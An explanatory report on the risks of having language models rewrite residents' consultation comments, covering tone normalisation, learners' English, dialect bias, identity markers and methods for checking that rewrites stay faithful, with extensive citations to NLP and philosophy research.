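Some people might welcome a calmer version of an angry comment because the anger could distract a model, or a councillor, from the complaint. Research in medicine offers indirect support for this. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions of patients in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, then asked models whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They treated the majority view of three doctors on the original description as the right answer.

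GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the originals, slightly more often than the individual doctors, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the tone was emotional. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. Some rewritten descriptions may have implied a different condition, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which the doctors' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o then lost an average of 3.6 points and Qwen 13 across the changes in tone and some changes in the patient's stated gender, while the doctors' accuracy barely changed. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, changed much less than that of the other two models, though it was less accurate on the originals.

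The models in the medical study often recommended more care than patients needed, and the changes in wording often strengthened this tendency. If a consultation model behaves the same way, it may give an angry comment higher priority than a calm one, even when both residents report the same three full buses. Rewriting both comments in the same tone would remove that advantage, which is fair if the council wants to know how full the buses are.

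Toning down comments is less fair if the council wants to know how much people mind. A consultation asks for opinions, and the strength of an opinion is part of the answer, whereas a doctor deciding whether somebody needs an X-ray can usually ignore how colourfully the patient describes the fall. The council could use the calmer versions to sort complaints by subject and the originals to judge strength of feeling, though a model that reads the originals may still react to their dialect.

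Toning down comments is most justified when a filter discards abusive comments before anybody reads them. A filter trained on labels that too often mark AAE as toxic, like those in the toxic-language datasets, could discard comments that contain no abuse. Even then, the rewriter needs to remove only what triggers the filter. For example, "Three full buses went past me this morning. Three! I am so sick of this route" contains no swearing but is still clearly angry.

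## What rewriters add to non-fluent comments

A learner's mistakes, unlike dialect grammar, may not follow any shared rule, so correcting a sentence often requires guessing what the writer meant.

Suppose a resident who is still learning English writes, "maybe you can stop the night bus in my road. my wife finish work at 2 and it is hard for her". He may want the council to add a night bus stop on his road, because his wife struggles to get home. Or he may want the council to reroute the bus away from his road, because his wife comes home exhausted and the bus keeps her awake.

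A fluent rewrite could be "The council should add a night bus stop on my road because my wife finishes work at 2 a.m. and has no other safe way to get home." An officer who saw only this clear, plausible version would not know that the resident might have wanted the opposite.

### The target hypothesis

Linguists who study learners' writing call the corrected version of a learner's sentence a target hypothesis. A poster by Reznicek, Krummes and colleagues quotes the linguist Corder, who described such versions as "correct utterances having the meaning intended by the learner". But the corrector usually has to infer that meaning from the learner's words alone.

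Reznicek, Lüdeling and Hirschmann explain in *Competing Target Hypotheses in the Falko Corpus* that nobody can mark an error without first assuming a correct version. They describe a 2008 study by Lüdeling in which five teachers of German marked the errors in several learners' sentences and wrote out the correct versions they had in mind. The five teachers did not all agree on any sentence, and they counted different errors because they had assumed different correct versions.

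Annotators of Falko, a collection of texts by advanced learners of German, write two corrected versions, called target hypotheses. In the minimal version, they correct only clear spelling and grammar mistakes, sentence by sentence. In the extended version, they use the whole text to reconstruct what the learner intended, so they can also change vocabulary and style. For example, one learner wrote that women wanted to work "gleich wie Männer", where "gleich" can mean "directly" or "equally". The learner probably meant "equally", but the minimal version keeps "gleich" because the sentence is grammatical if the word means "directly". The extended version replaces it with "genauso" ("just as").

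A minimal version of the bus comment would be "Maybe you can stop the night bus in my road. My wife finishes work at 2 and it is hard for her." Both readings are still possible in this version, but a rewriter who extends the comment has to choose between them.

Even a minimal correction can require the rewriter to guess what the writer meant. Suppose someone learning English writes, "the bus come late and i lose my job". This could mean "The bus came late and I lost my job", which describes something that has happened, or "The bus comes late and I will lose my job", which expresses a fear. The rewriter has to choose a tense to correct the verbs, but only the writer knows which is right.

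Falko's annotators follow detailed rules for these choices, such as preferring to change an adjective rather than the noun it describes. The rules keep the annotators consistent, but Reznicek and colleagues say they don't claim the rules capture any psychological reality. A council's rewriter could be just as consistent and still be wrong about what residents meant.

### How far people agree on a correction

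One common way to measure agreement is to give one annotator's corrected sentences to another and count how many the second leaves unchanged. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) reports 83% for Czech and cites 80% for Russian, 69.5% for Ukrainian and 63% for English. *UA-GEC* (2021) cites 37% and 59% for English from the same research, so the English figures are only a rough guide. The second annotator is checking whether a sentence is well formed, so they could accept either version of the comment about the lost job.

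Even a short sentence can have many valid corrections. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) had people correct 52 sentences by language learners, each no more than 15 words long, changing only what was necessary, and estimated that each sentence had over 1,000 valid corrections on average. Other people judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time.

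Many of these differences are probably harmless. For "This is especially to people who are overseas", one expert annotator wrote "especially true for" and another "especially relevant to". *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) found that valid corrections largely preserved the broad structure of meaning in learners' sentences. That measure is coarse, though, and might treat "I lost my job" and "I will lose my job" as equivalent.

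People who correct text also change its meaning by mistake. *MuCGEC* (2022), a dataset of corrected Chinese, reports rejecting 11.0% of annotators' submissions for this reason, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all submissions or only of the rejected ones.

### Four kinds of addition

The fluent rewrite of the night bus comment adds four things.

| Addition | In the comment | In the rewrite |
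|---|---|---|
| A resolved ambiguity | "stop the night bus in my road" | "add a night bus stop on my road" |
| A causal link | Two separate sentences | "because" |
| A reason not given | "it is hard for her" | "has no other safe way to get home" |
| A confidence not expressed | "maybe you can" | "The council should" |

The causal link has the most support, because the resident would otherwise have little reason to mention his wife's job. Other links are less certain. If a learner writes "you close the library. young people make trouble in the square", a rewriter may join the sentences with "so", but the learner could be making two separate complaints.

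Nothing the resident wrote supports the added phrase "no other safe way to get home". His wife may have a lift, or she may walk home safely but be tired of the long walk. A rewriter can also invent an example, such as by adding a detail about high steps to "bus is bad for old people".

A writer's confidence is harder to judge, because "maybe you can" could express doubt or be a learner's polite request. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) recommends that experts check the strength of claims in scientific text that a model has simplified. For a consultation comment, only the writer is really qualified to make that check, since it depends on how sure they were.

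### Overcorrection

Choshen and Abend found that older grammar-correction systems changed too little, making far fewer changes than people did, and argued that the usual tests encouraged this. A system got no credit for a valid correction unless it matched one of the few that the test's annotators had written.

Language models tend to change too much when they correct grammar, which researchers call overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes it as changing text that is already grammatical to make it more fluent. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on learners' essays. All seven overcorrected when the prompt simply told them to fix the grammatical and spelling errors.

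With that prompt, about 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's edits matched those of human annotators on the main test. The figure rose to 74% when the researchers told the model to make minimal edits, added worked examples and a list of 25 permitted types of correction, and gave it 15 sentences at a time. It reached 82% with a prompt they had refined through repeated testing.

The unmatched edits weren't all wrong, because a sentence can have many valid corrections. The scores also don't show how many edits changed the meaning. Replacing "large" with "big" and replacing "will lose" with "lost" could each count as one unmatched edit, though only the second changes the meaning.

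The models left more sentences unchanged when they received many at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% unchanged when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that each sentence gets less of the model's attention in a large batch, but they did not test this. Their sentences were unrelated, whereas a council would send many comments about the same buses, and the rewriter might add one resident's reason to another's comment.

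Majority voting is another way to reduce overcorrection. The same model corrects a sentence several times, and the program keeps the edits that most versions share. This should remove occasional inventions, but it wouldn't help with the night bus if the model chose the new stop every time.

### Ambiguity that models don't mention

A rewriter could report that a comment has two readings instead of silently choosing one, but models seldom do this unless asked to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. Given only the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most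 often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions were fluent but incomplete. Still, the gap suggests that a council should check comments for ambiguity in a separate step before rewriting them. It should expect false alarms, since many of the models also classified clear questions as ambiguous.

Background material made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. A council might give its rewriter the consultation document to help with place names and route numbers. If the document proposes new stops, the rewriter may become more confident that the resident wants a new stop.

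Better models may notice more of a comment's possible meanings. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger, more capable models tended to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. It also points out that a model that finds only one reading has no alternative to act on, so telling it to flag ambiguity won't help with that comment. Asking for alternatives can also produce poor ones. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open-weight models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and found that they often missed the other meaning, and suggested far-fetched ones when asked to explain the ambiguity.

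### Insertions in simplified text

The best counts of invented content come from research on text simplification, in which a model rewrites difficult text for a general audience. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) divided factual errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions.

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) reports 2,659 annotations of sentences from scientific abstracts that language models had simplified in 2024. Annotators marked 15.7% for adding new information that the reader didn't need, 5.7% for drifting off topic and 5.1% for replacing a concept with one that was too specific. They often disagreed about these errors, so the percentages are approximate.

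In simplification, some additions are welcome. If F_source is the set of facts in the original and F_new the set in the simplified version, the added facts are

F_new \ F_source,

meaning everything in the new version that was not in the original. Vendeville and colleagues treat an added fact as an error only if it is unimportant, off topic or false. A definition that helps the reader counts as a clarification. In a consultation, a helpful addition may be the most misleading kind. "Has no other safe way to get home" makes the resident's request easier to understand, but he never said it.

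*HALoGEN* (2025), which tested models from 2023 and 2024, found that about 5% of the statements in GPT-4's simplifications had no support in the source. The researchers also examined 100 unsupported statements from the better models and found insertions in 49, nearly all of which introduced a new idea. If the same proportion held for GPT-4, it would have inserted something in two or three of every 100 statements.

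Fluency alone does not indicate that a system has invented content. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the most fluent systems generally scored well for factual accuracy too. It warns that the remaining errors may be more insidious once readers come to trust the systems.

### What additions do to the totals

Even if the rewriter makes the best possible guess about each comment, the council's total can be badly wrong. Suppose 60 residents write ambiguous comments about stopping the night bus, of whom 35 want a new stop and 25 want the bus off their road. A rewriter that always chooses the more common reading will interpret 35 comments correctly, which is the best it can do without more information. But the council's chart will show all 60 residents in favour of a new stop and nobody against the night bus.

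Invented reasons can create a theme in a similar way. Suppose the rewriter adds a reason to 15 of 500 non-fluent comments (3%). If the reasons concern 15 different subjects, they will hardly affect the results. But if all 15 concern personal safety, and ten other residents raised safety themselves, the council will count 25 comments about it, even though the error rate is the same.

The second case is more likely with a single model than with a team of people, because the model will tend to fill similar gaps with the same familiar arguments. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's choice of one meaning where several are legitimate. It warns that widespread use of similar models could make interpretations uniform, and cites research in which models asked to name prominent figures kept returning to the same few people,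 whatever the language. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure themes in consultations, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Once an invented theme such as "personal safety" is on the list in a tool such as Consult, the model may also file comments under it to which the rewriter added nothing, such as "it is hard for her". Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that researchers who sort interviews by hand often set awkward passages aside and later revise their categories to fit them. Rewriting makes such passages less awkward, so analysts may never see a reason to revise the list of themes.

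Additions can also raise a comment's score, as reordering or dropping a hedge can, or lead a reader to give the comment less weight. An officer who knows that another night bus runs one street away may dismiss the resident's comment as inaccurate, even though the rewriter added the false claim.

### When to interpret and when to ask

Leaving an unclear comment alone also has drawbacks. An analyst with eight thousand comments to read may file it under "unclear", where nobody will act on it, and learners' comments would probably end up there more often than other people's. A model doing the sorting would probably settle on one reading anyway, but record it only as a label, which is harder to check than a rewritten sentence. Similarly, Reznicek and colleagues want annotators to write out their target hypotheses so that other researchers can see what the annotators decided.

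A council can also record more than one reading of a comment. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that models give several answers to an ambiguous request and state the interpretation behind each. With this approach, the council could report that 60 residents want a change to the night bus, but that it doesn't yet know which change.

Sometimes the council can ask the resident what he meant. Before he submits his comment, an online form could ask, "Do you want the night bus to pick up passengers on your road, or to stop using your road?" It should also let him answer "neither". At a workshop or a library help desk, a member of staff could ask him, preferably in a language he speaks well. To ask him after he has submitted the comment, the council needs his contact details, his permission and enough time before the analysis ends, so it can't do this if he sent an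 anonymous postcard.

Each question takes time and burdens people who already find it hard to write in English. Asking is still worthwhile when the two readings would lead to different decisions, as they do for the night bus. If the resident doesn't reply, the council can use the minimal correction and mark the comment as ambiguous.

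## When who is speaking is part of what is said

The resident who wrote about the night bus also mentioned that his wife finishes work at 2 a.m. If he confirms that he wants a new stop, the rewriter might produce "Please add a night bus stop on my road." The request is accurate, but the council would no longer learn that someone on the road comes home from work at that hour.

His mention of his wife's shift is an identity marker, a word, statement or feature of style that shows who the speaker is or what they have lived through. Rewriters may remove such markers without being told to, as Abdulhai and colleagues' models did when they cut pronouns from students' accounts of themselves. How much the removal matters depends on the marker's role in the comment.

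### Four roles and a test

An identity marker in a comment can be irrelevant to the point, evidence for it, the basis for a right to be consulted, or the claim itself. A reader can find out which by deleting the marker and checking whether the comment still means the same thing. The comments in the table are invented.

| Role | The comment | Without the marker | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | I'm a grandad of six and the timetable at the Mill Lane stop is last year's. | The timetable at the Mill Lane stop is last year's. | Nothing. The council still has to replace the timetable. |
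| Evidence | I do night shifts, there is no bus at five. | There is no bus at five. | The council loses a first-hand report that somebody needs the bus. |
| Ground of a right | I rent one of the Mill Lane flats. You promised to ask us before you moved the stop. | You promised to ask people before you moved the stop. | A promise to the tenants becomes a vague promise to the public, which the council may never have made. |
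| The claim itself | The drivers don't stop when it's only Black kids waiting. | The drivers don't stop when it's only kids waiting. | A complaint about racism becomes a complaint about how drivers treat children. |

Rewriting the night-shift comment as "There is no bus at five" removes the mention of night shifts, which gave the resident's reason and was the only sign that "five" meant five in the morning. An officer who reads the rewritten comment may look up the afternoon timetable, find a bus at two minutes past five, and record the resident as mistaken.

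A list of sensitive words can't replace the test, because the same words can have any of the four roles. "I'm deaf" is irrelevant to a complaint about litter. It is evidence when the writer says the new loudspeakers don't help her catch her bus. If the council promised to ask deaf passengers about the loudspeakers, being deaf gives her a right to a say. If she writes that ticket staff shout at her because she is deaf, it is part of the complaint.

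Applying the test to one comment at a time can also mislead. Suppose 60 residents complain that the council never answered their letters about broken street lights, and 45 of them mention that they are Somali. Each complaint is complete without that detail. But if a rewriter removes it from all 45, the council will not notice that most of the unanswered letters came from one community. The pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as where the broken lights are, but the council would have no reason to look for one.

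Rewriters can also weaken a marker without deleting it. "Night-shift workers need a bus at five" still mentions night shifts, but it is a general opinion that anybody could hold, while the original was a report from someone who had stood at the stop.

### Markers in the style

People also show who they are by how they write. Sociolinguists use the term social meaning for what a choice of words, grammar or spelling conveys about the writer and the situation, beyond its literal content. In *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021) discuss how language technology could take account of it.

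The deletion test needs adjusting for dialect. A rewriter can delete "I do night shifts" and leave the rest of the comment alone, but can only remove a dialect by replacing it with another style. Standard English has its own social meaning, since readers may associate it with schooling and office work, so the rewritten comment suggests a different writer.

Rewriting a comment into standard English often leaves its point intact, as with a complaint about a missed bin, but some comments depend on the language they are written in. Suppose a resident writes in Scots, which some people count as a dialect of English and others as a separate language: "Ye pit oot the notice in English an Polish but no in oor ain tongue." A faithful standard version is "You published the notice in English and Polish but not in our own language." This version keeps every statement, but an officer reading it can no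 longer tell which language the resident wants.

A rewriter can also misread a community's own terms. In many Black American churches, "mother" is a title for a respected older woman. A resident who writes "the church mothers need the 14 on Sundays" probably means elderly passengers. If the rewriter changes this to "mothers who attend church", the council may plan for women with prams instead.

Information about who is writing can also help a program interpret a comment. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of computational research on language and society, cites several studies that improved language tools by accounting for social differences in how people write. A model given the information that the resident spoke AAE might interpret "the 14 be late" better than one without it. However, style is a poor guide to any one person's identity, because people often borrow expressions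 from each other.

### The case for hiding markers

A model can't penalise dialect that has been removed from a comment. The same argument applies to removing a stated fact, such as an address on an estate with a bad reputation. It is most convincing when the dialect or fact is irrelevant to the point being made. The grandad's timetable is out of date whoever he is, so neither his age nor his grammar should change the score.

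Hiding markers also fits one ideal of democratic discussion, which Young describes in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*. In this version, citizens put aside local loyalties and particular affiliations and look for what they have in common. On that view, a comment should persuade by its reasons, and a good reason for moving a bus stop is equally good whether a tenant or a landlord gives it. Hiding markers can also protect privacy, because a summary that quotes "the only wheelchair user on Mill Lane" identifies that person.

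Rewriting comments rarely hides who is speaking completely, since a program may still be able to tell which ones began as dialect. It also makes unfair treatment harder to detect. If the council discards the original comments along with the markers of who is speaking, it can't check later whether deaf or Somali residents got lower scores than other people.

### Greeting, rhetoric and stories

Iris Marion Young, the political theorist who described that ideal, was one of its best-known critics. *Elements of communicative democracy*, a page of college course notes from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as saying that democratic communication needs greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. These forms help people speak "across difference" when they have little understanding in common.

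People use greetings to acknowledge one another before they argue. A comment might begin, "Good morning, it's Mrs Osei from the Marsh estate again, thank you for mending the shelter." A rewriter looking for the point would probably cut all of it, and the deletion test would allow the cut because no request depends on the greeting. Young's argument is a reason to think the test is too narrow. Mrs Osei uses the greeting to tell officers that she has written before, noticed what they did and expects them to treat her as someone they know.

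According to *Rhetoric*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, Young wanted respect for emotional and figurative language partly because rhetoric places a speaker in relation to the audience. Suppose a resident writes, "You lot drive in from Oakfield and tell us to walk." A rewriter could turn this into "Councillors do not use the local bus service." The rewrite keeps the factual accusation but drops "you" and "us", along with the complaint that one neighbourhood makes decisions for another.

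A council can learn things from stories that it didn't know to ask about. Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Storytelling* explains that, for Young, stories reveal what people in a particular social position have experienced, what they value and how society looks from that position. A hospital cleaner might describe waiting in the lobby after her shift until the first bus at ten past six, afraid that the guard will move her on. If her comment were rewritten as "Earlier buses are needed", it would be sorted under the right theme, but the council might never learn about the guard. Speaking to the hospital could help her long before a new timetable does.

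In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) questioned whether deliberation should be the model for democratic politics. She proposed testimony instead, in which people give their own perspective without first having to find common ground or sound calm. According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and Young both objected that allowing only rational argument in a discussion favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes those who speak with emotion or rhetoric.

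Normalisation may answer this objection only in part. It would give everybody the favoured style, but a rewriter can only translate what that style allows. If it treats Mrs Osei's greeting or the cleaner's fear of the guard as padding, it excludes parts of what they wrote rather than the writers themselves. Whether standard English should be the favoured style is a separate dispute, about the belief that one variety is inherently correct.

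Stories and rhetoric have drawbacks too. One cleaner's account doesn't show how many people need a bus at five, and a moving comment can win support for a bad plan. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式* (roughly, "On plural modes of communication in deliberation"), accepts both if they meet minimum standards, and considers where in a democratic process each is useful. It makes sense for a council to separate the stages. A model that counts requests for an early bus needs only the request, but councillors deciding whether to pay for one should read the cleaner's story.

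### Who gets believed

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) defines the central case of that injustice as one in which a speaker gets less credibility than she should because the hearer is prejudiced about her social identity. An innocent mistake doesn't count. In Fricker's example, a philosopher gives too little weight to a man's view on ethics because she wrongly believes he is a medic. Fricker says that this does him no real injustice.

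Fricker's distinction is close to the one between misreading and prejudice. An officer who misreads a complaint has made a mistake, but one who thinks less of it because of its dialect has wronged the resident. Whether a language model can be prejudiced in her sense is debatable, since she traces the wrong to something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement. Still, officers who rely on a biased model's scores will give some residents less credibility than they deserve.

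Fricker's account supports hiding style. She points out that a speaker's accent often affects how much listeners believe them and what listeners assume about their background. Dialect probably has a similar effect in writing.

Fricker's account also gives a reason not to hide a speaker's experience. She holds that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A night-shift worker is well placed to know which buses run at five, so her job is a reason to believe her. If the rewriter removes the mention of her job, a conscientious officer may give her complaint less weight, even without prejudice.

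Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is falsely charged with raping a white woman. He testifies that he used to help her with chores because she "didn't have nobody to help her", and that he felt sorry for her. Correcting his double negative would not have helped him, because the jurors could see who he was and could not accept a Black man's pity for a white woman.

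In an anonymous transcript, the same sentence would be ordinary sympathy, and a jury might well have believed it. But nobody reading it would understand why it was dangerous for him to say. Hiding his identity would have protected him from the jurors' prejudice, but it would also have hidden that prejudice from anyone reading the record. A council has a similar choice with the complaint about Black children at the bus stop, except that the complaint itself is about the children's race.

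Prejudice can also change what people are willing to say. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson holds hearers responsible, since their ignorance leads them to fail the speakers who depend on them. The Feminist Wire's interview with Dotson quotes two terms from the article. Testimonial quieting happens when an audience fails to recognise a speaker as someone who knows. Testimonial smothering happens when a speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks the audience can take in.

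A resident who expects the council to dismiss a complaint about racism might write only that the buses don't stop. Normalisation could make her more willing to speak if she trusts the rewriter to hide her dialect and keep her point. But if she hears that the rewriter deletes mentions of race, she has less reason to include them. These arguments are philosophical, and only a study of participants could show which effect is larger.

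In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson regard smothering as a form of paternalism because the speaker interferes with what her audience can find out, for the audience's benefit, without consulting it. A rewriter that deletes "Black" to protect the resident goes further, because it consults neither the council nor the resident before interfering with what the council can find out.

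### The French trial of anonymous CVs

France has tested hiding applicants' identities in hiring. In 2006, it passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. In 2009, the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, instead began a voluntary ten-month trial in eight of the country's hundred departments. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the results.

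J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from the research network that the three economists work with, describes the experiment's design. Pôle Emploi invited firms to take part, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed. For each job, an agent chose applicants with suitable skills. A random draw then decided whether the firm received their CVs as usual or without the name, address, photograph, age, gender, nationality and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants. They classed applicants as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

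The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below that for other candidates with ordinary CVs, and about 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so the interviews that minority candidates lost went to other candidates.

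Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations that work together. Firms that volunteered were already more favourable to minority candidates than firms that declined. The volunteering firms also seem to have made allowances for minority candidates, for instance by overlooking gaps in their work history, which were more common in this group. Employers reading anonymous CVs still saw the gaps but no longer had any reason to excuse them.

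The French trial tested only firms that volunteered, so it can't support The Connexion's conclusion that French employers don't discriminate by origin and even favour minority candidates. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* cautions that a compulsory scheme might have had quite different effects, since it would have included less sympathetic firms. The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results, so nobody learned what a compulsory scheme would have done.

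### How far the comparison holds

The finding about work histories is the easiest to apply here. Suppose a resident writes, "sorry its short, i look after my husband an only get ten minutes. the 14 needs a ramp." If the rewriter removes the apology and the mention of the husband, leaving only "The 14 needs a ramp", a model that scores comments for detail will probably give it a low mark. An officer who knew why the comment was short might have excused its brevity.

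The overall result carries over less easily, because it depended on employers who were inclined to be generous. A model that marks down AAE already puts its speakers at a disadvantage, so hiding the dialect could well help them. But the models Hofmann and colleagues tested gave far more favourable answers when the questions named African Americans openly, so a rewriter that deletes "as a Black resident" but leaves in a habitual "be" could make things worse for the speaker. This is a guess based on how models describe groups, and nobody has tested it on comments that mention race.

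Councils also choose whether to adopt normalisation. Those most worried about dialect bias may employ staff who already take extra care with comments in dialect, as the French firms did with CVs. Those staff can't do this if they receive only the rewritten versions.

The two settings also differ in whether people have to compete. An interview for one job candidate usually means none for another, but a council can count everybody's comment. Fricker similarly points out that credibility isn't generally scarce, since believing one person need not mean believing another less. But a council that sends its councillors only the twenty highest-scoring comments makes credibility scarce, and its consultation looks more like a job competition.

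### Keeping the experience and changing the style

One compromise is to keep everything participants state about themselves and change only the style. Under this rule, "i do nights at the hospital an aint no bus at five" becomes "I do nights at the hospital and there isn't a bus at five." This removes the dialect but keeps the evidence. It is probably the best a rewriter can do for most comments about buses.

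The rule doesn't help when the stated experience is what triggers the prejudice. A resident might write, "I just got out of prison and the probation office is on the 14." Keeping the first half exposes him to a lower score, but deleting it removes much of why the bus matters to him. No rewriting can solve this, because the words that explain his need also trigger the prejudice.

The style can also be evidence for what the writer states. Suppose a learner writes, "I am here 8 month, my English is small, I cannot read your letter." The compromise gives "I have been here for eight months and my English is limited, so I could not read your letter." An officer may wonder how someone who writes like that failed to understand a letter about bin collections, because the rewrite has removed the errors that showed the learner's limited English.

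Complaints about language itself are the hardest cases. "Y'all treat us like we stupid cause of how we talk" becomes "You treat us as if we were stupid because of how we talk." The rewrite keeps the full statement, but an officer who sees only that version can't tell how the resident talks and may find the complaint puzzling. Comments like this one, and the one in Scots, need to reach councillors in their original wording.

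## Checking that a rewritten comment still says what its author meant

A wrong rewrite usually reads well, so a council can find it only by comparing it with the original comment. Doing that by hand for eight thousand comments would take longer than reading the originals, which is the work the council wanted to avoid. So programs have to do most of the checking, and people check a sample. The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most effort.

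| Check | What goes in | What comes out | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Both versions and lists of words | Differences in hedges, negatives and first-person words | "The 14 be late" becomes "The 14 is late." |
| Similarity score | Both versions | A number | "I will lose my job" becomes "I lost my job." |
| Translation back into the dialect | The rewrite | A second dialect text to compare with the original | A wrong rewrite that the return translation repairs |
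| Entailment in both directions | Both versions | Two yes-or-no answers | A calmer tone |
| Comparison claim by claim | Both versions | A list of claims kept, lost, added or changed | A reading of the dialect that the checker also gets wrong |
| Judgement by speakers of the dialect | Both versions | "Same", "partly the same" or "changed", with a reason | A meaning that only the author knows |
| Approval by the author | Both versions, shown to the author | Approval, a correction or a refusal | A mistake in English that the author can't read well |

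### Counting words

A program that counts hedges would detect that "i guess" was missing from the rewritten comment about the grandmother's bus stop. Counts of negatives are harder to compare because AAE can use several negative words for one negation. "They ain't tell nobody nothing about no cuts" has four, and the faithful version, "They didn't tell anybody anything about any cuts", has one. The program should check only whether each version contains a negative. This would catch "I ain't got no problem with the bus lane" becoming "I do have a problem", but not "Don't nobody use that crossing", which means that nobody uses it, becoming "Do not use that crossing".

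The check also depends on which words are on its list. For a study of rewritten scientific claims, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compiled 39 cautious words, including "usually" but not "maybe", "kinda" or "I guess". A council using this list would get a false alarm when a rewriter correctly changed "be late" to "is usually late", and would miss the change when it dropped "i guess".

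They also wrote a rule that flags a rewrite if it adds a hedge just before a number, a unit or a comparison, as when "30%" becomes "roughly 30%". The rule flagged 26.3% of the claims a model had rewritten in a cautious tone. When people read a sample of the cautious rewrites that passed, 21.9% of their judgements were that the meaning had changed. A rule like this helps find one kind of error, but passing it is weak evidence that a rewrite is faithful.

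A check can also pass a rewrite merely because the check and the rewriter use the same rules. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained a model on artificial Korean dialect and scored its output by counting dialect words from a list. By that score, the artificial data gave 91.8% of the improvement that real data gave. When Han removed a fifth of the words from the rules that made the training data and scored the model only on those words, the figure fell to 8.1%. Three measures that didn't depend on the list did not fall.

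Suppose a council tells its rewriter to replace "be" with "is usually", then checks the rewrites by looking for "usually". If a resident writes "the 14 gon be late on strike day" and the rewriter turns it into "The 14 is usually late on strike days", the check will pass the rewrite even though the resident was predicting a single delay.

### Similarity scores

BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, represents each word or piece of a word by an embedding that depends on its context. It matches every piece of the rewrite to the closest piece of the original, and the average closeness is the precision (P). Matching in the other direction gives the recall (R). The two are combined with the same F1 formula that Klisura and colleagues used for answers about privacy policies. Because the score averages over the whole comment, changing one word has little effect on it, even when adding or removing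 "not" reverses the meaning.

Dialect makes these scores less reliable. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, compared standard sentences with two kinds of variant. For "as recently as April", the dialect variant was the Indian English "recently only in April", and the altered variant was "as recently as May". A score m that is fair to the dialect should satisfy

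m(standard, dialect) > m(standard, altered)

for any alteration that changes the meaning. Several leading scores failed this test in English, Portuguese and Mandarin, and in many cases rated the altered sentence as the closer match. Extra training in recognising regional varieties improved the results.

A council could have the same problem, because "The 14 is late" looks more like "the 14 be late" than "The 14 is usually late" does. If the council rejected every rewrite below some similarity score, it might reject the faithful version and keep the wrong one.

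Sun and colleagues acknowledge that linguists dispute whether sentences in different dialects are ever fully equivalent, since two sentences may be equivalent for some purposes but not others. "The 14 is usually late" is close enough to the resident's comment to sort it by theme, but not to check it against punctuality records.

Irregular spelling causes similar problems. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, studied Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. They paired two spellings of "Six members of staff have been treated for injuries" with a version in which the staff were punished instead. The scores they tested could not reliably evaluate Swiss German, especially for single passages. Training on Swiss German text and artificial typing errors helped, but still left much room for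 improvement. Newer scores may do better, but a council would have to test them on its own residents' spelling.

### Translating back into the dialect

Back-translation seems to avoid this unfairness, because the two texts it compares are in the same dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used it to validate REAL-AAE, the 17,479 tweets behind its DGI and cDGI results. Gemini 3 Flash translated the tweets into standard English and back, and the originals and back-translations had an average BERTScore F1 of 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02).

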